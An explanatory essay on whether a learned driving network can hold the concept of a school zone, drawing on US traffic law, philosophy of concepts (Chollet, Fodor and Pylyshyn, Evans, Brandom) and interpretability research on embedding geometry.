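# Can a driving network have the concept of a school zone?

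## What a school zone is, and what a driving network has to go on

A school zone is a stretch of road near a school where special traffic rules apply, most often a lower speed limit. An authority creates the zone by an order or ordinance, usually for particular hours and in some places only while children are present. The category is awkward for a machine that learns to drive, because a street's appearance doesn't make it a school zone. A driving network starts from camera images and other sensor readings, and training adjusts it until its output resembles good driving. The dispute is over whether learning from examples can lead such a network to represent the category itself, or only the fences, crosswalks and small pedestrians that usually go with it. Robotaxi incidents near schools have made the question practically important.

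### The legal definition

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national rulebook for signs, signals and road markings, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) defines a school zone as "a designated roadway segment" approaching, beside and beyond school buildings or grounds, or one along which school-related activities occur. (Revision 1, which took effect on 5 March 2026, made what the Federal Register (2026) describes as minor technical corrections and editorial fixes.) A segment is therefore a school zone only if someone with the authority to designate it has done so, and it can be one where no school building stands. "School" is also an official status, which belongs to institutions that the state education authority recognises for at least one grade from kindergarten to twelfth, or to whatever else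 the state chooses to count, so a nursery may not qualify even if it has the same railings and morning queue of cars as a school.

States fill in the rest differently. Under the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.302*, a "school crossing zone" is a reduced-speed zone that a local authority designates to help children cross the street on their way to or from school "during the time the reduced speed limit applies", so the definition depends on the time. *School Speed Zones*, from the state transport department (TxDOT), lists the usual hours as about 45 minutes before school opens until classes begin, the lunch period, and the half hour after school closes. Where the department puts up the signs, flashing beacons mark those periods, and it needs an order or ordinance before any sign goes up. In 2023, *H.B. No. 2652*, by the Texas legislator Frazier, proposed adding that school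 must be in session that day, but the code as of May 2025 does not include those words.

California's current rule depends instead on whether children are present. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 382* (2025) keeps it in force until 2031. The default limit is 25 mph beside a school with a "SCHOOL" warning sign while children are going to or leaving the school during school hours or the noon recess. The limit also applies beside unfenced school grounds while children are using them. The current section never uses the phrase "school zone". Its replacement defines a school zone as a signed area of highway within 500 feet of school grounds, unless signs set other bounds. From 1 January 2031, the limit there will be 20 mph when a beacon is flashing, during hours printed on a sign, or when a sign carries the words "children are present" and children are present. Children behind a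 fence, gate or other barrier do not count as present. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2024), the bill's sponsor, counted only six other states that mandate the children-present condition.

On the same street, with beacons and a "SCHOOL" sign, the Texas and California codes can apply the reduced limit at different times. If the beacons are flashing at eight in the morning and no children are nearby, the reduced limit applies in Texas but not under California's present section. After 2031, it will also apply in California if the street has the right sign. If the beacons are off half an hour later and a few late pupils are walking to the gate, the reduced limit applies under California's present section but not in Texas.

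Of the designation, the stretch of road, the time condition and the children, only the children can be seen without a sign, and they are not easy to identify. *School Zone When Flashing for CAV* (2025) gives the example of a person in a hoodie and jeans, who could be an adult or a child. It comes from the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD), which proposes changes to the federal manual. A plaque reading "Mon-Fri" is not much more help, since a driver still has to know about summer holidays and teacher service days. The committee recommended that the manual put the flashing beacon first, for both human and automated drivers. The recommendation has no official force unless FHWA adopts it.

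### Why no single picture settles the matter

Road authorities put up signs because the road alone does not show its legal status, but signs mark only points along a school zone. FHWA's *Traffic Control for School Areas* (2023) requires authorities to post a sign where a designated zone begins. They may leave the end of the zone unmarked, but must mark the end of any reduced speed limit. Halfway through a zone with a reduced limit, a car may have the start sign behind it and the end sign out of view around a bend, so its forward camera records only asphalt, parked cars and a hedge. A frame taken fifty yards past the end sign could show the same scene, even though the reduced limit no longer applies there.

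This limit applies to any method that uses the frame alone. A network whose only input is the frame gives identical outputs for identical frames. If the school limit applies on a fraction p of the occasions when a particular frame turns up, the lowest error rate the network can reach on that frame is the smaller of p and 1 − p, no matter how large it is or how long it is trained.

Images taken from the same spot at different times can be ambiguous too. A quiet street at ten to eight on a school day can look exactly as it does at ten to eight on a teacher service day. A still picture can show a flashing beacon as dark, because the lamp is off for part of every cycle. Even a clearly visible sign may not be enough, because FHWA gives the standard School sign four uses, and plaques distinguish only the two that concern crossings. Without a plaque, the sign may mark the start of a designated school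 zone or only warn of a school nearby, in which case the speed limit doesn't change.

The deciding information has to come from outside the current picture, often from some distance back along the road. This doesn't mean that a network cannot have the category, since a person shown the same photograph, with no idea where or when it was taken, would do no better. Drivers manage because they remember the sign they passed, or know the neighbourhood and the date. FHWA's guidance is that a reduced-speed zone should begin between 200 and 500 feet before the school grounds or crossing. At 25 mph a car covers about 37 feet a second, so it passes the sign 5 to 14 seconds before it reaches the grounds. A network whose input covers only the last two seconds is hardly better off than one with a single frame, unless it has a memory, a map or some other source of that information.

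### Three ways to tell a car

Many automated cars carry a detailed map in which engineers can mark a stretch of road as a school zone and record its speed limit and hours. The car works out its position and looks these up. This distinguishes the identical frames, since they come from different coordinates. But the map can be out of date. According to the City of Santa Clara's *School Zone 15 MPH Speed Limits*, in June 2025 the council approved lowering the limit from 25 to 15 mph when children are present, and the new limit applies on streets where the new signs are posted. A map from that spring has the wrong limit for those streets. Stored hours go out of date even faster, because in Texas, as TxDOT notes, a school district and the operator of the beacons can agree on different hours for a school event.

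Alternatively, the car can read the signs. A sign recogniser, usually a trained network, detects "school speed limit 20 when flashing" and passes the result to hand-written rules, which lower the limit if the lamp is flashing and keep it lowered until the end sign. The rules supply the memory that a single frame lacks. This design also has an explicit category of school zone, because the code contains a variable for it. Its problems are practical. A parked lorry can hide the sign, or the plaque may read "when children are present", in which case another component has to decide who is a child.

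The remaining route is to learn from human driving. Engineers record what the sensors received and the path the human driver took, and they train a network to reproduce the path. Nobody needs to label the school zones. If drivers slow down in school zones, training pushes the network to use whatever in the input predicts the slowing. These cues include the beacon, a crossing guard, a row of yellow buses and perhaps a certain style of brick building. A cue is called a shortcut if it goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. Human driving is also an unreliable guide to the law, because some drivers ignore the sign and brake only for a child.

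Cars can combine these methods, for instance by giving a learned network the map attribute as an extra input. But whether the category is there is only unclear when at least part of the job is learned, because otherwise someone put it there by hand.

### What is inside a driving network

A neural network is made of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a stored weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is its input vector, h is its vector of activations, φ is the simple function, and W and b are the weights and constants, which change during training.

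The network's earlier layers turn a camera image, or several seconds of video, into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that later layers use in place of the original. This list is called an embedding, or feature vector. If it had only two numbers, we could plot each street scene as a dot on paper. With several hundred, each scene is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, where we can still measure how close two scenes are and in which direction one lies from the other.

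An end-to-end driving network is one network trained to turn sensor input into a planned path, with no hand-written rules between. In its simplest form, training lowers the sum of ‖q̂ₜ − qₜ‖² over the next few seconds, where qₜ is the human driver's position at moment t and q̂ₜ is the position in the network's plan. The formula has no term for school zones, but it does penalise a network for failing to tell when a school limit applies. Suppose that drivers behind one particular view do 20 mph half the time, when the school limit applies, and 35 mph the other half. A network that has only this view gets its lowest average error by planning for 27.5 mph, which is too fast when the limit applies and too slow when it doesn't. (A network that outputs several candidate paths need not average them, but it still has no way to choose between them.) If the input also contains the sign from ten seconds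 ago, or the time of day, then using it lowers the error. Training might therefore produce some internal distinction between the two cases. This reason to expect one is weaker than it looks, because any cue that predicts the drivers' speed lowers the error, whether or not it matches the ordinance.

### Two kinds of geometry

Sceptics sometimes call what a driving network learns "merely geometric". The word has two meanings here, and the complaint is interesting in only one of them. Road geometry consists of the positions, distances, lanes and speeds in the street. Activation geometry is how embeddings are arranged in activation space, including the distances and directions between them and the regions they occupy.

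The claim that a driving network represents only road geometry could be false. Imagine two streets with the same layout and traffic, one of which has a school-zone sign at its entrance. If a network's embeddings of the two streets still differ halfway along, in a consistent way that traces back to the sign, then the network has registered something other than layout. That difference would itself be geometric in the second sense, a displacement in activation space, because everything in a network is a vector. But a vector can represent something other than road geometry, just as a string of bits on a hard disk can encode a contract. What the vector represents depends on which inputs produce it, what later layers compute from it, and how the planned path would change if it were different.

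The role also distinguishes a concept from a category. A category is any group of things that a system treats alike, such as streets with a long fence on the right. A concept is a category that the system can also apply to new cues, combine with other categories and use to draw inferences. A driver with the concept of a school zone can understand a hand-lettered school notice, work out that a holiday changes things, and expect a child to step out from behind a bus. The views disagree about how much of this a network must do to have the concept.

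Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a network *can* represent the category, which depends on the input. A network given the map attribute can copy it with a single unit, a network given one ambiguous frame cannot represent the category at all, and the debatable cases lie in between. The second is whether trained networks *do* represent it. This has to be tested by experiment, because a network able to learn the distinction may have learned a shortcut instead. The third is whether the representation *governs* the driving. A network's activations might separate school streets from other streets quite reliably, based on the buildings, while the planned speed depends only on the nearest pedestrian. Such a car would pass a flashing beacon on an empty street at full speed, even though its activations contained the information that it was near a school.

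## The case that learned vectors fall short of concepts

A sceptic can accept that a driving network's activations differ between school streets and other streets but deny that the network has the concept of a school zone. On this view, training gives the network a very good measure of how similar scenes are, which is not enough for a concept.

### A chain of smooth transformations

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for building neural networks, put the argument in geometric terms in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras Blog. He describes each layer as moving points from one space to another, and the layers together as one complicated transformation. He compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper, with each layer undoing a few folds. The transformation has to be smooth because the usual training method calculates how a small change in each weight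 would change the error.

Chollet concludes that a network can learn a task only if a learnable, continuous transformation leads from the inputs to the right outputs and the training data cover the inputs densely. He calls the result local generalization, meaning that the network handles inputs close to its training data but soon fails beyond them. People manage "extreme generalization" because they build abstract models and can think through situations they have never met. His evidence included captioning systems that produced absurd captions for slightly unusual pictures, and a classifier that labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon after a change too small to see. He also wrote that a network learning to move a human body around a city would have to die many thousands of times before it avoided cars, and would have to relearn most of what it had learned in a new city.

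In the simplest Texas case, the reduced limit depends on three yes-or-no conditions: the car has passed the start sign, it has not yet passed the end sign, and the beacon is flashing. One line of code covers all eight combinations, but a network that only interpolates needs examples near each one, on each kind of street. Ten such conditions give 1,024 combinations, many of which rarely appear in recorded driving. If Chollet's argument is right, the car should do well on a weekday morning in a familiar suburb, and badly when the beacon flashes for an evening event outside a building that doesn't look like a school.

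Smoothness by itself adds little to this case. The legal status of the road changes abruptly at the sign, and although a continuous function can't jump, it can rise as steeply as we like. Let x be the distance in metres past the sign. One unit can compute max(0, kx) and another max(0, kx − 1). The first minus the second is 0 before the sign, rises to 1 over the next 1/k metres, and stays there. With k = 100, the rise takes one centimetre. Chollet concedes the general point in the current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*: discrete programs can be embedded in a continuous space, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients will pass through any set of points.

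The remaining argument is that training on ordinary driving might teach the network a shortcut instead of the step at the sign. This is a serious problem, but continuity doesn't make it impossible to solve.

### Which road the limit applies to

An older objection is about how representations combine. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They pointed out that anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and they called this property of thought systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book would lack it, because one can memorise any line without the next. They explained systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

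Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network offers no such guarantee, because what one unit stands for implies nothing about what the others stand for. A network could be "aRb sighted but bRa blind". It might be able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They were prepared to bet that even animals are not generally like that. They also expected related inferences to go together, so a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer it from "P and Q". A car that slows for a sign, a flashing beacon and a crossing guard together, but not for the sign and beacon alone, would fail a similar test.

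In school zones, the problem arises at any junction where the main road has the school limit and the side street has the ordinary one. A driver who can understand this arrangement can also understand the reverse. But a network that only lists what is present (school limit, ordinary limit, main road, side street) produces the same list for both. Separate features for "school limit on the main road" and "school limit on the side street" would distinguish the two cases, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to a proposal by the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton applies here. If the features are atomic, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". Thousands of examples of one would then teach the network nothing about the other. To meet the objection, a car would need a single element for the school limit that it could attach to either road.

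The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how vectors can represent which thing fills which role, using a method called tensor product binding. Each thing and each role has a vector, and binding multiplies every number in the thing's vector by every number in the role's vector. Let the school limit be s = (1, 0) and the ordinary limit be o = (0, 1). Let the role "applies on the main road" be m = (0.6, 0.8) and the role "applies on the side street" be d = (0.8, −0.6).

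With the school limit on the main road, the sum of the two bindings is a square of four numbers:

s⊗m + o⊗d = rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6)

With the limits exchanged, it is a different square:

o⊗m + s⊗d = rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8)

Adding s and o would have given (1, 1) both times. A later layer can recover the main road's limit by multiplying each row by m, number by number, and adding up the results within each row. In the first case the top row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the school limit. In the second case it is (0, 1), the ordinary limit. The recovery is exact because m and d have length 1 and lie at right angles. None of the four numbers stands for "school limit on the main road", and the same s is used for both roads. However, the method takes a lot of computation, since binding two lists of 300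 numbers requires 90,000 multiplications.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this did not answer the challenge. They argued that s and m are not present in the four numbers the way words are present in a sentence, so they can't cause the next thought. They added that a network could just as easily lack the scheme, which leaves systematicity an accident. McLaughlin later argued in *Systematicity redux* that connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by building a symbol system out of units, in which case they have no alternative to offer. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had often tried to put structured representations into networks, so the real disagreement had to lie elsewhere. By 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* appeared, there were several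 more candidate models, but it was still unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

It doesn't matter for a car if its network only implements a symbol system, which is the second horn of the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know what kind of machine the mind is, and they accepted that a network can implement a symbol system. A driving network that had come to implement one, with a reusable element for the school limit, would pass their test. Smolensky's construction shows that a network's activations can contain such an element, but it gives no reason to think that training on human driving would produce one. If the school is nearly always on the main road, training would do little to make the network represent the limit separately from the road.

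### Any street the car can pick out

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans made a related demand, known as the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G. Fodor and Pylyshyn offered systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory has to explain, while Evans's constraint is a condition for having the thought at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as free recombinability: someone with the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think that Anji loves Bryce, that Bryce loves Anji, and the same of anyone else they can think about.

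Suppose that a car can represent Elm Street as a school zone and the harbour road as wet. To meet Evans's condition, it must also be able to represent the harbour road as a school zone. The harbour road could be one, since a school zone need not have a school building. But if every school zone in the training data had a brick building and a fence, the network may have no representation of the designation separate from those features. The closest it could come would be an embedding of the harbour road with some brick and fence features mixed in. The car should also be able to represent Elm Street as no longer a school zone if an authority withdraws the designation, even though the building is still there.

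Evans also held that perception delivers information that doesn't yet involve concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, he thought of this information as input to a separate system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. An embedding could therefore register every detail of Elm Street, including the sign ten seconds back, and still be only the input. In a car that passes the output of its perception system to hand-written rules, it is fairly clear where the second system would begin. An end-to-end driving network has no such boundary, so applying Evans's picture to it means finding out whether its later layers do anything that should count as applying a concept.

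Several philosophers think Evans's generality constraint is too strong. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, so having the concept of a school zone doesn't require being able to think that Tuesday is one. *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version of the constraint and objects to two arguments for the strong one. Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions, sets some aside as ill-motivated, and argues that the rest support the claim that invertebrates have genuine concepts. If an insect can meet the constraint, a driving network doesn't fail it merely because it is unlike a person.

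This reply does not answer the harbour road objection. Even a weak version of the requirement would require a thinker to apply a predicate across a reasonable range of cases, and that range surely includes any street that an authority may lawfully designate as a school zone.

### A detector that draws no conclusions

The third argument goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he argued that someone who reliably responds to green things with the word "green" doesn't yet have the concept of green. They also have to know, for instance, in what light one can tell a thing's colour by looking, which requires many other concepts. Robert Brandom, who developed the idea from the 1990s on, uses the example of a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it draws no conclusions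 from what it squawks, such as that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. For Brandom, having a concept means mastering its inferential role, which consists of what follows from applying it, what counts as a reason for applying it, and what rules it out.

A phone app that chimes at every "SCHOOL" sign is in the parrot's position. So is a driving network with a unit that tracks school zones perfectly but affects only the brake. To have anything like an inferential role, the same internal state would need to have many effects. It would lower the planned speed, leave more room beside a parked bus, and raise the probability the network gives to a child appearing from behind a hedge. The state would also need to respond to the right evidence. A notice that the school is closed for the summer should undo most of these effects together, but a change in the colour of the fence should undo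 none.

Brandom sets a stricter standard. He thinks a concept user must be able to give reasons and ask others for theirs. By this standard, a driving model that writes out a reason for each manoeuvre looks more promising than one that outputs only a path, provided the reason reflects how the model chose the path.

The usual objection is that Brandom's standard excludes too many creatures. Infants sort objects into kinds before they can speak, and animals track prey, avoid predators and remember where food is, all without justifying anything. Brandom accepts this and treats such abilities as reliable responses that fall short of concepts. But then saying that a car lacks a concept is a weak criticism, since a guide dog also lacks the concept of a kerb in Brandom's sense and still stops at kerbs.

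The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a less demanding approach, on which a concept is a body of information about a kind of thing that a thinker uses to categorise things and draw inferences about them. This approach keeps the abilities that matter for driving and drops the requirement to argue with others. An engineer could also test whether a network meets this standard by changing one premise, such as whether school is in session, and measuring which of the car's predictions change.

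### What became of Chollet's examples

Unlike the older arguments, Chollet's Keras Blog essay made predictions that we can now check. He wrote that deep learning could not handle programming, long-term planning or the scientific method, no matter how much data one used. He claimed that even with millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a model to produce the code from a description. He called even learning to sort a list "tremendously difficult".

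The prediction about programming has failed. Models now write much production code, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims state-of-the-art coding results for that family of models. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but outside testers have also watched models program. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, tested a later OpenAI model on unfamiliar games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a maze game with guards and moving patrols, in which the model could run code. The model wrote one program to solve the maze and others for combat and the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

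Results on the foundation's own benchmarks are mixed. Chollet designed the first, ARC-AGI, in 2018 and 2019 to measure how well a system copes with novelty. Each task shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For years the results supported his view. He writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the scores of base models (those that answer without extended reasoning) rose only from 0 to about 10%. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 a task.

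The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24% on the private tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The closing chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* is therefore out of date in describing ARC-AGI-2 as completely unsolved.

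Chollet has narrowed his argument but still holds it. In the current edition, the limits apply to a network whose weights stay fixed after training and that only retrieves and blends what it has stored. He thinks the change in 2024 came from test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution or keeps learning while it works on the problem. Chollet and colleagues likewise attribute the progress of 2025 to "refinement loops", which improve a candidate solution to each task step by step. A critic could fairly call this a retreat, since the 2017 essay made no exception for a network that runs in a loop, and a trained network still supplies the proposals at each step.

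The book also contains a distinction that fits the school zone rather well. Value-centric abstraction groups things by similarity. After seeing enough beetles, one forms a few prototypes and assigns each new beetle to the nearest. Program-centric abstraction looks for exactly the same structure in things that may look nothing alike, as a programmer does who notices that two pieces of code perform the same steps. Chollet thinks that deep learning is very good at the first and has "basically no ability" to produce the second. A typical school street, with its railings and its morning queue of cars, is a prototype. The legal school zone has the other kind of unity, since a harbour road and a suburban avenue both count if an authority has designated them. (Those who take concepts to be regions or directions in a space of embeddings would not accept that similarity is so limited.)

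### Long reasoning and a single pass

The systems that produced the ARC results differ from a driving network in ways that matter to the argument, so those results don't show that a driving network can have the concept of a school zone.

Language models and driving networks differ partly in how many steps they take. A language model that reasons at length feeds its own output back in, perhaps thousands of times, so it can write down a rule, try it and replace it. A driving network must produce a path within a fraction of a second, and in the simplest design the signal passes through the layers once. The information kept between passes can greatly change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra when the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The best result was 99.9%, when the test setup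 also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, long deliberation before each move can't be the whole explanation, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the more favourable setup with reasoning effort set to "none". Even then, it played over many turns and could reuse its earlier work, which a network with one frame and no memory cannot do. Some driving networks carry a vector forward from moment to moment. Chollet allows that this kind of loop makes a network "a bit more" than a geometric transformation, though he still considers it extremely limited. But such a loop might be enough to retain information about the sign the car has passed.

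ARC tasks also differ from driving in their inputs. An ARC task uses small grids of clean symbols, and ARC Prize notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed, closed-ended rules. On a school street, a driving network has to work from millions of pixels, sometimes with a lorry blocking the sign. A system could therefore be excellent at finding the rule behind a few grids and still miss a beacon in low sun.

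Language models and driving networks also learn from different data. A language model's training text includes traffic codes, council minutes and parents' complaints about speeding, so it can learn from words how schools, holidays, speed limits and children are connected. A network trained only to reproduce human paths has to learn these connections from their effects on how people drive, and on a holiday morning the effect may be a few miles an hour. Vision-language-action models, which adapt a network trained on images and text to driving, arguably learn from both sources. But if such a model outputs its path without first reasoning about the situation, it may have learned the connections from text and still not use them at the beacon.

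Chollet doesn't regard working robotaxis as counterexamples either. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes Waymo's car as a hybrid that uses learned perception to keep a hand-designed 3D model of its surroundings up to date, and he credits this combination for the car's performance. If that's right, the car's handling of school zones could come as much from its engineers' assumptions as from anything it learned. His argument applies most directly to an end-to-end network that has fixed weights, computes each plan in one quick pass and was never trained on text.

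## The case that concepts are geometric structures

Similarity depends on what one measures, but Chollet's contrast between grouping by similarity and grouping by shared structure assumes that similar things look alike. The harbour road and Elm Street are very different if we compare their buildings and fences, but similar if we compare them by whether an authority has designated them as school zones. Some philosophers and researchers base a theory of concepts on this point. They think that having a concept consists in having a space with the right dimensions and a region or direction in it, so a representation can be both conceptual and geometric.

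### Regions and prototypes

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed the best-known version of this view in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). As *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) explains, he offered it as an alternative to logical accounts of concepts and to accounts that reduce concepts to associations. He starts from quality dimensions, such as weight, temperature, hue and brightness. Some dimensions are inseparable, since nothing can have a hue without having a brightness. A domain is a set of inseparable dimensions that can be separated from all others. A property like "red" is a region within one domain. A concept like "apple" combines regions from several domains, such as colour, shape and taste, and weights each domain by how much it matters to the concept.

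Gärdenfors requires the region for a property to be convex, which means it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) gives his two grounds for this: experiments on how people divide the space of colours, and the fact that convex regions are easy to learn.

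Convexity also explains why some examples of a category seem more typical than others. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) describes the prototype, or most typical example, as the centre of the region, with typicality falling off towards the edges. One can also begin with the prototypes and let them divide the space. If the prototypes are the points p₁ to pₙ, the cell of prototype pᵢ contains every point x for which

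‖x − pᵢ‖ ≤ ‖x − pⱼ‖ for every other prototype pⱼ.

Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi tessellation. With ordinary straight-line distance, its cells are always convex. To see why, square both sides. The term ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves

2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·x + ‖pⱼ‖² − ‖pᵢ‖² ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. For each pⱼ, this inequality picks out everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is called a half-space. The cell is the overlap of these half-spaces, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.

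Whether the school zone is convex depends on the dimensions. It is convex along the road, because it is an unbroken stretch, but not in clock time. Under the usual Texas hours, the reduced limit may apply at eight and at noon but not at ten, which lies halfway between. A theorist can make the category convex again by replacing clock time with a dimension for whether the beacon is flashing, but a network has to learn its dimensions.

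Which regions count as convex also depends on how distance is measured. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) points out that under city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, the only convex sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box is a poor fit for "child" because it limits height and age separately, though the two are correlated. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017), which uses "adult" and "child" as its example, instead proposes star-shaped regions, which need only contain the straight lines from their points to a centre. California's current rule applies only when children are there, so representing the rule involves the same problem of representing "child".

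### A direction and a threshold

The inequality for a cell has the form w·x + b ≥ 0, where w and b depend only on the two prototypes. A unit in a neural network computes the same kind of sum. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store many of their concepts as directions. If h is a layer's vector of activations and w is a concept's direction, w·h + b measures how far h lies on the concept's side of the boundary.

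A stricter version of the hypothesis also requires that moving h along w make the concept more likely without changing anything that can vary independently of it. If a driving network had such a direction for the school zone, it would meet Evans's demand about the harbour road. Adding w to the embedding of the harbour road would give an embedding of the same road as a school zone, still wet and still without a fence. If adding w also added a fence, w would be a mixture of the designation and its usual surroundings.

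Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model turns a text into a vector, and it has another vector for every word it can output. A word is more probable when the dot product of its vector and the text's vector is larger. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for concepts in the word vectors of Google's Gemma-2B. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. Their theory predicts that words in the category will be at 1 along this vector and other words at 0. The held-out nouns were near 1, and random words were near 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words were also near 0, so the result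 depends on which vector belongs to which word.

In the same theory, a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a flat-sided solid with one alternative at each corner. Levels of a hierarchy are at right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", because making an output more likely to be about animals shouldn't favour mammals over birds. In one test, Park and colleagues added the step from "plant" to "animal" to the text's vector. This multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 (an average rise of 5.13 in log odds). The odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly moved on average, but individual pairs often shifted by a factor of three (the standard deviation was 1.2 in log odds). Because of how the last layer works, the shift is the same for every text, so the test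 measures the word vectors rather than how the model processes a sentence.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes are nearly inevitable. It reports finding them in categories made of random objects, and even in untrained word vectors. For example, let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1, standing for three unrelated words. The vector for a made-up category of all three is m = (a + b + c)/3, and the vector for a made-up subcategory containing only the first word is a. Then m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so m and a − m are perpendicular even though the categories are arbitrary. Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's 2,048, and the method begins with a transformation that spreads the word vectors out further.

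The version of Park and colleagues' paper published in 2025 has a control that partly answers this. In the small case, the right angle arises because the words of the subcategory all belong to the larger category. Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the subcategory's sample was no longer contained in the larger category's. The real word vectors still produced right angles, while the shuffled ones had a cosine of about −0.2, which is far from a right angle in so many dimensions. So some of the right angles reflect meaning. The polytopes are weak evidence, since nonsense categories have them too. The best evidence for the linear hypothesis is the simpler finding about held-out words.

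The method covers only the final layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to intermediate layers and to names such as Babe Ruth. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another. In simple word embeddings, the main directions of variation separate the large branches of WordNet first and the finer ones later, and large language models show the same pattern. This explanation makes it more credible that networks have this geometry, but it also makes the geometry weaker evidence of understanding. Beacons, crossing guards and yellow buses also appear together, so a driving network might group them under something like "school" without ever separating the designation from the things that accompany it.

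### What a vision model keeps apart

DINOv2, a vision network from Meta, is closer to a driving network in that it learned from images with no labels or text. It cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a vector of 768 numbers. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate each vector as a sum of 8 features from a learned dictionary of 32,000. These sums accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the vectors. Fel and colleagues then measured which features simple classifiers relied on in three tasks.

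Depth estimation used features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. So a network that had seen only flat pictures had learned cues to the layout of a scene, which in a street would be road geometry. The fifty most important features for tracing objects all lay along outlines.

In object recognition, one of the three most important features for several kinds of animal was active everywhere except on the animal. It disappeared when the experimenters masked the animal, so it wasn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and read them as a kind of negation, meaning that the animal is in the picture but not at this spot. The activation at a patch of grass therefore depends on something outside that patch. Recognising a school zone requires a similar dependence, because a piece of asphalt halfway along belongs to the zone through a designation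 that the asphalt doesn't show. But the animal is in the same picture as the grass, while the car may have passed the zone's start sign ten seconds earlier.

Features in the dictionary that served the same task clustered together, and some came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts at the two ends of one line. The strict form of the linear hypothesis instead predicts a great many directions, nearly all close to perpendicular. How often features were active together explained only about 8% of the variation in how similar their directions were, so co-occurrence shapes the geometry much less in this network than it seems to for words.

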